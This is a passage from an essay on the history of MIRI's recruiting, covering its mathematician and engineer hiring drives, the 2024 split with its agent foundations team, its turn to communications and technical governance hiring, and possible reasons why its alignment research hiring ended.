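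This reply addresses the charge that MIRI had given up on alignment research altogether, but it does less to explain the decision about this team. MIRI's stated reason was that the work would not produce results soon enough, but a long pause would remove that difficulty. On MIRI's own assumptions, the decision is justified only if a pause was too unlikely to plan around or if agent foundations would achieve little even with decades more. Another participant asked what alignment work MIRI would now find promising, and nobody replied.

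Someone who was helping the departing researchers gave a better argument for the split. This person had at first thought it a very bad move and drafted an open letter against it, arguing that the research might be critical and should be ready in case AI systems could one day speed it up. After talking with the team, the helper decided that the researchers would be better off in their own organisation than in one whose leaders had little hope for their work. The researchers could then raise their own money and control their agenda and budget.

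Another commenter argued that separation would let MIRI take more controversial political positions without tying the researchers to them, and let the researchers approach funders who disagreed with MIRI's politics. Both arguments favour independence, but they did not require MIRI to leave the researchers without an institution in July. At the time of the discussion, the team had no agreed leadership or shared agenda, and the person helping it was still trying to arrange fiscal sponsorship elsewhere.

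### Hiring for communication and governance

MIRI was growing again by then, but it was hiring different kinds of people. After changing its strategy, it had appointed two senior managers, Gretta Duleba for communications and Lisa Thiergart for research. Harlan Stewart reported in April 2024 that MIRI was finishing another round of hiring for communications and expected to expand that team significantly over the next year. Stewart was a recent recruit who had taught mathematics and programming and worked as a researcher at AI Impacts. MIRI wanted him to run its newsletter and other outreach.

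The new work required people who could explain AI risk to readers with no technical background. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) named policymakers and their staff as the main audience. MIRI also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the general public, whose opinions elected politicians have to consider. Most of its material for these audiences would be introductory. MIRI did not expect to persuade a large majority of recognised AI experts, and did not think it had to.

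MIRI's readers disagreed about this choice of audience. In the discussion of the June newsletter, one commenter urged MIRI to spend more effort answering well-informed critics, whom AI companies could call as witnesses if Congress ever considered a halt. The same commenter complained that people posting in their spare time were out-arguing MIRI's paid staff. Another thought that MIRI should give priority to policymakers who were new to the subject, since they would have different questions from those of regular LessWrong readers. Answering the critics would have required hiring people much like MIRI's researchers, while a gift for plain explanation mattered more for reaching policymakers.

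MIRI also started a technical governance team to do technical research on how governments could limit, monitor or verify AI development. In April 2024 the team consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI hoped to have five to eight people by the end of the year. Barnett had recently written a report with Jeremy Gillen, also at MIRI, on why powerful AI systems would be misaligned by default. His move shows that people with a background in alignment could still get jobs at MIRI, though no longer mainly to solve alignment.

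The team's first tasks included finding weaknesses in AI companies' safety policies and answering requests for advice from bodies such as the US standards agency NIST, the European Union and the United Nations. It later studied whether governments could monitor the computing power used to develop the most advanced AI. Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train such systems, so a government that could track the chips and check how they were used would have some means of enforcing a halt to development. The team looked for verification methods that the chips' owners could not tamper with.

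A good technical governance researcher needs to understand how developers train AI systems, what an inspector could measure, and what a law could require. They also have to work faster than the mathematicians MIRI once hired, who were expected to go years, perhaps, between important results. A researcher answering a government's request for comments has to meet its deadline. In its advert *Technical Governance Researcher*, MIRI said it wanted a versatile team that could quickly produce a wide range of research.

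In 2013, MIRI's mathematicians mostly had to write up their own results, but writing later became a specialist job on the research side as well. MIRI hired Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, as a technical writer to help the governance team produce more and make its research clear to the people who needed it.

In 2025 the communications staff worked mainly on the launch of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that argues for stopping the development of superintelligent AI. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. According to MIRI (2025), the communications team had about seven full-time members by December, including Yudkowsky and Soares, whose research ideas had shaped MIRI's hiring for most of its history.

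### Recruiting for 2026

MIRI wanted to hire many more people in 2026. For governance work, it sought people with policy experience, writers who could make dense technical ideas engaging, and capable researchers who needed little direction. It also wanted more spokespeople, because Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers were handling most of its meetings with policymakers.

MIRI (2025) hoped to hire two to eight communications staff within three months. The posts included a social media manager, a managing editor, and someone to build relationships with journalists and online video makers. MIRI also wanted an analyst to find out which explanations worked and which confused people. In an example of a possible future team meeting, one staff member reports on a trial of half a dozen metaphors for a single point that the public often misunderstood.

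MIRI began with its existing contacts, as it often had when recruiting mathematicians, and asked them to tell friends with suitable skills about the jobs. It planned to search more widely from January, on sites such as LinkedIn. It no longer required recruits to work in Berkeley, and offered remote work to anyone who preferred it. It expected to pay most recruits between $80,000 and $160,000 a year, and much more for an exceptional candidate. It also invited a nationally known media figure worth $500,000 a year to get in touch.

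Money limited this hiring more than it had when MIRI stopped expanding its research. MIRI was unsure whether it could afford one or two new communications staff or many more. At the end of 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It raised just over $1.8 million and secured the matching funds. Even if the match came on top of that, the total was about $3.4 million, a little over half the target.

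Before the fundraiser, MIRI had worried that donors who had supported its alignment research might not pay for policy and communication. The result is consistent with that worry but does not confirm it, because MIRI had described the target as ambitious and had not run a fundraiser since 2019.

MIRI returned to its old method of watching people work before offering them a job, this time to recruit governance researchers. In December 2025 it announced an eight-week fellowship for the following spring and summer. *Announcing* (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, 2025) describes finding full-time staff as one of the fellowship's main goals. The application form took 45 to 60 minutes to complete, compared with two minutes for the first summer fellows programme.

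Fellows were to work 40 hours a week on a research project, with guidance from the governance team. They would spend the first week together in Berkeley and then work remotely. The pay was $1,200 a week, according to the grants directory Granted AI. The fellowship was nearly as long as MIRI's 2018 summer internships. MIRI also planned to mentor people who might work on technical governance elsewhere, just as it had once helped newcomers enter alignment.

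Alignment research had become a small part of MIRI's work. In December 2025 MIRI said it continued to support "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", without naming the people or projects. Its 2026 budget set aside about $2.3 million for research, but this included most of its governance work, so the figure doesn't show how much it planned to spend on alignment.

In spring 2026, MIRI listed David Abecassis and Peter Barnett among its technical governance researchers and Alex Beck as a communications generalist. It listed Brian Abeyta only as a researcher, which could mean either alignment or governance. MIRI announced plans to hire for communications and governance that year, but not for alignment research.

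## What the recruiting achieved, and what explains its end

MIRI came close to its hiring target of about ten for engineers, adding eight research staff in two years, with a ninth due. A year later it gave up the project it had most wanted them for. Its earlier search for mathematicians fell further short of its target but led to most of the research that people still build on. How successful the recruiting was therefore depends on whether one counts hires, research or later careers.

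### The two hiring drives compared

| | Mathematicians, 2013–2017 | Engineers, 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | About ten researchers in all | About ten more research staff in two years |
| Result | Seven researchers at the end of 2016 | Eight more, with a ninth due |
| Main ways in | Research workshops, summer fellows programme, research associate posts | AIRCS workshops, internships, job trials |
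| What MIRI saw before hiring | Often a year or more of work on its problems | An interview and a workshop, sometimes months of trial work |
| Main task | Finding problems and solving them | Building and testing the ideas of a few senior researchers |
| What ended it | MIRI parted with the team in June 2024 | MIRI gave up the main project in December 2020 |

The engineering drive gained MIRI eight people in two years, which was faster than its recruiting between early 2014 and mid-2017. Ten researchers joined in that period, but at least two of them had left by July 2017, so MIRI gained at most eight in a little over three years.

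The order reverses if one counts research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen lists nine lines of work from MIRI and researchers close to it that his group wants to continue, including logical induction, corrigibility, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. Only "Risks from Learned Optimization" has much connection with the engineering drive, because MIRI later hired its lead author, Evan Hubinger. But he wrote it as an intern, and it is a theoretical argument that needed no team of engineers. Gillen used to work at MIRI and was listing what his own team values, so his list favours theory. Even so, it would be hard to draw up a comparable list for the engineers.

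A count of hires also leaves out people who contributed without joining the research staff. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, attended an introductory workshop in May 2015 and later became a research associate. Appel came from the University of Nevada, Reno, to a weekend workshop for newcomers in March 2017, a year before his internship. The philosopher Ben Levinstein attended a workshop on decision theory in August 2015. He and Nate Soares then wrote "Cheating Death in Damascus", on how to choose when someone else can predict the choice. According to MIRI (2019), the paper was accepted by *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most respected journals in its field.

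Much of the engineers' work remains private, so the public record may be unfair to them. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) warned that its public work was generally unrepresentative of its research as a whole. But people who could see the private work were not much more positive. In an online discussion after MIRI's 2025 book came out, one employee, giving a personal view, called a large research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet but said it had produced essentially nothing. Those dates are later than the ones MIRI gives for its 2017 project, so the employee may have meant that project's last stage or the experiments that followed it.

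### Twelve recruits

The first seven people in the table wrote MIRI's mathematical research agenda or helped write "Logical Induction" or "Embedded Agency". "Embedded Agency", by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, introduces the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The other five people in the table are the last that MIRI named as research hires during the engineering drive.

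| Recruit | Background | Route to MIRI | Joined (left) | Main public work at MIRI | Later position (date of record) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benja Fallenstein | Mathematics degree, University of Vienna | Research on the Löbian obstacle, then four workshops in 2013 | 2014 | Research agenda; trust in successors | Unconfirmed |
| Nate Soares | Software engineer at Google | Self-study, then the December 2013 workshop | 2014 | Research agenda; "Logical Induction" | Still at MIRI, in communications (December 2025) |
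| Jessica Taylor | Research on how agents reason about their equals | Work with Fallenstein and Paul Christiano | 2015 (2017) | Machine-learning agenda; "Logical Induction" | Independent (November 2017) |
| Andrew Critch | Doctorate in mathematics; trader | CFAR, then the July 2013 workshop | 2015 | "Logical Induction"; cooperation between programs | UC Berkeley (November 2017) |
| Scott Garrabrant | Doctorate in mathematics, UCLA | May 2015 workshop, then research associate | 2015 (2024) | "Logical Induction"; "Embedded Agency"; Cartesian frames | Resolution (2026) |
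| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Doctoral student in logic, UC Berkeley | Research associate | 2017 | "Logical Induction" | Unconfirmed |
| Abram Demski | Researcher at the University of Southern California | 2013 workshops | 2017 (2024) | "Embedded Agency"; decision theory | Resolution (2026) |
| Edward Kmett | Leading Haskell developer | Hired to continue his own work | 2018 | Fast, reliable programming languages | Unconfirmed |
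| Evan Hubinger | Designed the programming language Coconut; interned at OpenAI | 2018 internship | 2019 | "Risks from Learned Optimization"; comparison of 11 safety proposals | Unconfirmed |
| Jeremy Schlatter | Engineer at Google and OpenAI | Not stated | 2019 | None named | Unconfirmed |
| Rafe Kennedy | Physics and philosophy at Oxford; data science | Not stated | 2019 | None named | Unconfirmed |
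| Seraphina Nix | Mathematics degree, Oberlin College | Not stated | 2020 | None named | Unconfirmed |

The selection favours the mathematicians, because the people chosen from the first drive wrote well-known work, while those chosen from the second had little time before December 2020. It cannot be used to calculate a success rate for either drive. "Unconfirmed" means only that the person's position in 2025 or 2026 is uncertain, and they may well still work on alignment.

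Garrabrant and Demski are working together again, on a new agent foundations team that they joined in 2026. The other members are Gillen, Kaarel Hänni and Sam Eisenstat, the mathematician who refuted Garrabrant's conjecture at the May 2015 workshop. Four of the five had worked at MIRI. They are studying how minds form concepts, when one agent should trust another, and what better foundations for game theory would look like.

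Their employer, Resolution, is a new nonprofit whose founders include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. It hopes to combine theory with experiments and to automate much of the research. Resolution reported its funding in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, which was MIRI's largest donor in 2020. The team plans a search much like the one MIRI gave up, recruiting more experienced researchers soon and interns and junior researchers later.

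This is good evidence that MIRI chose some people with a lasting commitment to its problems. They continued the work after MIRI stopped paying for it, and Demski did so while unemployed. It is weak evidence about the typical recruit, though, because these researchers announced a team together, which makes their current positions easy to confirm. Soares, whom MIRI hired to do mathematics, now instead tries to persuade the public that nobody should build superintelligent AI.

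Some of the most prominent workshop participants never joined MIRI's staff. MIRI lists Jan Leike at its Oxford workshop in November 2013 and again in June 2015. He later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team until he left in 2024. Paul Christiano, who attended the 2012 trial and several later workshops, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 (MIRI, 2024). MIRI can claim little credit for either career, since both men were already interested in alignment when they came, but their attendance shows that it could attract very able people.

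### A shortage of people

One possible reason MIRI stopped hiring researchers is that it could not find enough suitable people. It had complained of a "talent bottleneck" in 2015, and one of its staff made the same complaint more precisely in 2022.

The staff member described two kinds of people MIRI still wanted. By far the top priority was people who could come up with promising new ideas for alignment, but they seemed to be rare. MIRI also wanted people who could run a large alignment project mostly on their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky had a handful of ideas that the staff member thought worth pursuing, but each needed a leader who could see what was promising in it and develop it without constant correction. The staff member compared finding such a leader to finding a good founder for a company, with the added difficulty that the founder had to care about someone else's idea.

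The employee who later reviewed MIRI's projects similarly concluded that a project had a chance only if someone with a clear and ambitious vision owned it. MIRI could hire a strong programmer through an interview and a workshop, but it had no comparable way to find someone who could take over one of Yudkowsky's ideas. Anyone able to lead such a project was also likely to have ideas of their own.

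A shortage of people alone does not explain why MIRI stopped recruiting. It nearly met its target for engineers, and more than 170 people applied for 30 places on its 2018 summer fellows programme. After 2020 it sent promising candidates to Redwood Research because it had few roles for them. In 2024 it parted with mathematicians it had spent years finding.

A shortage of people able to set a research direction is a much better explanation for the end of recruiting. When the 2017 project failed, MIRI had a large team and plenty of money but no replacement its leaders believed in, so hiring more engineers would not have helped.

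Yet some of its researchers did set their own directions. Around December 2018, Demski decided it was a mistake to treat learning and decision-making as separate problems, and changed his research accordingly. By 2020 he had what he called a "large-ish" result against causal decision theory, the view that one should judge an action by what it would cause. He argued that someone who follows it can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

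Hubinger also had his own plan. He compared 11 proposals for safe AI by asking whether each would give the system the right training objective and whether the system would adopt that objective as its goal. He also asked whether developers could afford to train the system and whether it would perform well enough for them to choose it over a less safe one.

Soares and Yudkowsky did not make any of this MIRI's main project. So MIRI lacked people whose research directions they found convincing. Perhaps very few good directions exist, or perhaps their standard was so strict, or so particular, that they rejected good ones. MIRI's hiring record is consistent with both possibilities.

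### A research approach that did not work

Soares said that the 2017 project had largely failed, though he did not know whether to blame the execution, the problem or the theory. In December 2019 he had described the kind of insight that felt like progress to him, such as noticing that order theory, the mathematics of putting things in order, was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems. An insight like that can simplify a theory without bringing anyone closer to an AI system that people can align. A year later, he had lost hope in the project.

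This explains the end of the engineering drive well. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling back the research because it had made less concrete progress than expected, so MIRI no longer needed most of the engineers. But MIRI was not scaling back agent foundations then, and the mathematicians continued for another three and a half years. The failure of the 2017 project therefore cannot by itself explain why they left.

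People at MIRI continued to value the agent foundations team's work. The employee who thought the large research push had produced nothing called the team a "slam dunk at the time" and believed many of its ideas had become basic to how AI researchers discuss agency. MIRI's announcement of the parting also praised the team's "stellar work". An employer has reasons to be polite about departing colleagues, but the employee wrote after they had left and was blunt about other projects.

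Some researchers are harsher about MIRI's own mathematics and more hopeful about other people's. In one online discussion, a researcher agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that the work MIRI used to fund probably would not yield many useful results. But the researcher thought it wrong to extend this judgement to all mathematical research on agents, and named four promising lines of work:

- natural abstractions, the hypothesis that very different minds will form many of the same high-level concepts
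- singular learning theory, which relates what a neural network learns to the geometry of the possible solutions
- computational mechanics, which studies what a system must keep track of internally in order to predict well
- incomplete preferences, which concerns agents that do not rank every pair of options and so might be easier to keep under control

As far as the researcher knew, Soares and Yudkowsky had paid attention only to the first. If any of the four is as promising as the researcher thinks, MIRI could have kept hiring mathematicians after it became disappointed with its own approach. In December 2020 it was considering hosting several different approaches, and it had the money to try.

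But MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about nearly everyone else's research as well as their own. The disagreement, which nobody can yet settle by experiment, is about whether a theory tested on today's systems or on simplified models will still hold for a system much more intelligent than its designers.

Resolution is betting that theory will help, arguing that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" because theory can show which experiments deserve attention. Some of its founders come from Timaeus, known for its work on singular learning theory. The grant it received shows that a major funder doesn't share MIRI's pessimism about alignment theory, but it pays for future research and isn't evidence that the approach works.

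There is also a case that MIRI's approach failed in an unusually harmless way. In the discussion of *What Just Happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, one commenter criticised MIRI for having planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team, and said that more funding in 2016 would have paid for that attempt. Another asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, and argued that in any case the plan "failed gracefully", because its first step was to solve agent foundations. MIRI got stuck on the theory and never reached the stage of building anything dangerous. Its recruits still had mathematics that they and others could use.

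### Secrecy

Demski believes that secrecy slowed MIRI's research by cutting researchers off from feedback, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Secrecy may also have made it harder to choose recruits. Eisenstat showed his ability by refuting Garrabrant's conjecture, which he could do only because he was able to see it. Outsiders couldn't see the work of the 2017 project, so MIRI had to rely on interviews, workshops and trials to judge them. Candidates had to decide whether the work suited them without knowing much about it.

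The results of the two drives are consistent with this explanation. "Logical Induction" appeared about three and a half years after MIRI decided to put research first. The 2017 project had about as much time but produced no comparable public result. Soares could not tell which of his three possible causes was to blame, and outside experts might have helped him if they could have read the theory.

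But the two projects differed in much more than secrecy. The 2017 project aimed to replace the basic method of modern machine learning, which was far more ambitious than finding a good way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. It might have failed just as badly if it had been public. MIRI also kept much of its other research private by default, including some that ran alongside the published mathematics, so outsiders can't cleanly compare its open and secret work.

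Secrecy evidently did not stop MIRI from filling its engineering posts, but it may have prolonged the project. MIRI moved away from the 2017 research in 2020, once its researchers were getting faster feedback from each other. If outsiders had been able to criticise the theory in 2018, MIRI might have repaired it or dropped it sooner. The 2024 parting is even harder to blame on secrecy, because the agent foundations team had published a good deal and its leaders knew the work well.

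Demski gives no example of a result MIRI missed or a researcher it lost because of secrecy. MIRI adopted the policy because it thought some results might help others build dangerous AI. If it was right, the policy may have been justified even if it slowed research.

### Too little time

MIRI's official explanation is that alignment research "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster" (MIRI, 2024). This explanation applies both to dropping the main project and to parting with the mathematicians, since MIRI's leaders gave lack of time as a reason for each.

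It also explains how MIRI could praise a team and still let it go. In 2022, the staff member who listed the people MIRI wanted said that Soares and Yudkowsky thought their past research had achieved something, but that results came too slowly for humanity's survival to depend on them. A leader with that view could admire a team's results and still doubt that anyone should be paid to produce more.

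Gillen accepts much of the argument. He thinks agent foundations, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if developers build superintelligence soon, and that delaying or stopping the race towards it is generally more important. But he sees value in adding to the knowledge that alignment will need, and hopes AI tools will speed up the research, though he isn't sure how much they will help. When his team was deciding whether to join Resolution, he worried that automating alignment research might also speed up AI in general and leave less time.

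People who share MIRI's fear that time is short can reasonably disagree about whether to fund this work, because the research could matter a great deal if superintelligence arrives later than expected or governments manage to delay it. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024) said that MIRI had grown more pessimistic about research producing results in time if policy failed to delay superintelligence. By that reasoning, successful policy work would make the mathematicians more useful.

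MIRI's history also shows that a shorter deadline need not stop hiring. In April 2017 its senior staff said that AGI would probably arrive sooner than they had thought, and MIRI responded by looking for engineers. Soares and Yudkowsky had new ideas at the time that they hoped would work fast enough. The shortage of time ended research hiring only because, by the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had lost that hope and had no other research plan they believed in.

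The best recruits also became useful quickly. Garrabrant helped produce "Logical Induction" sixteen months after his first listed workshop, and Hubinger's paper began to appear within a year of his internship. In 2023, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was that nine years remained, enough time for several more discoveries at that pace.

It is much less clear that nine years would be enough to turn such discoveries into a way of building safe AI. Critch, for example, extended the April 2013 workshop's result on cooperation to programs with limited computing resources. MIRI didn't announce his paper until December 2020, partly because of a delay in publishing, but even the extended result concerned idealised programs that can read each other's code. In August 2024, eight years after "Logical Induction", Demski's main research question was still when one intelligent system can trust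 another.
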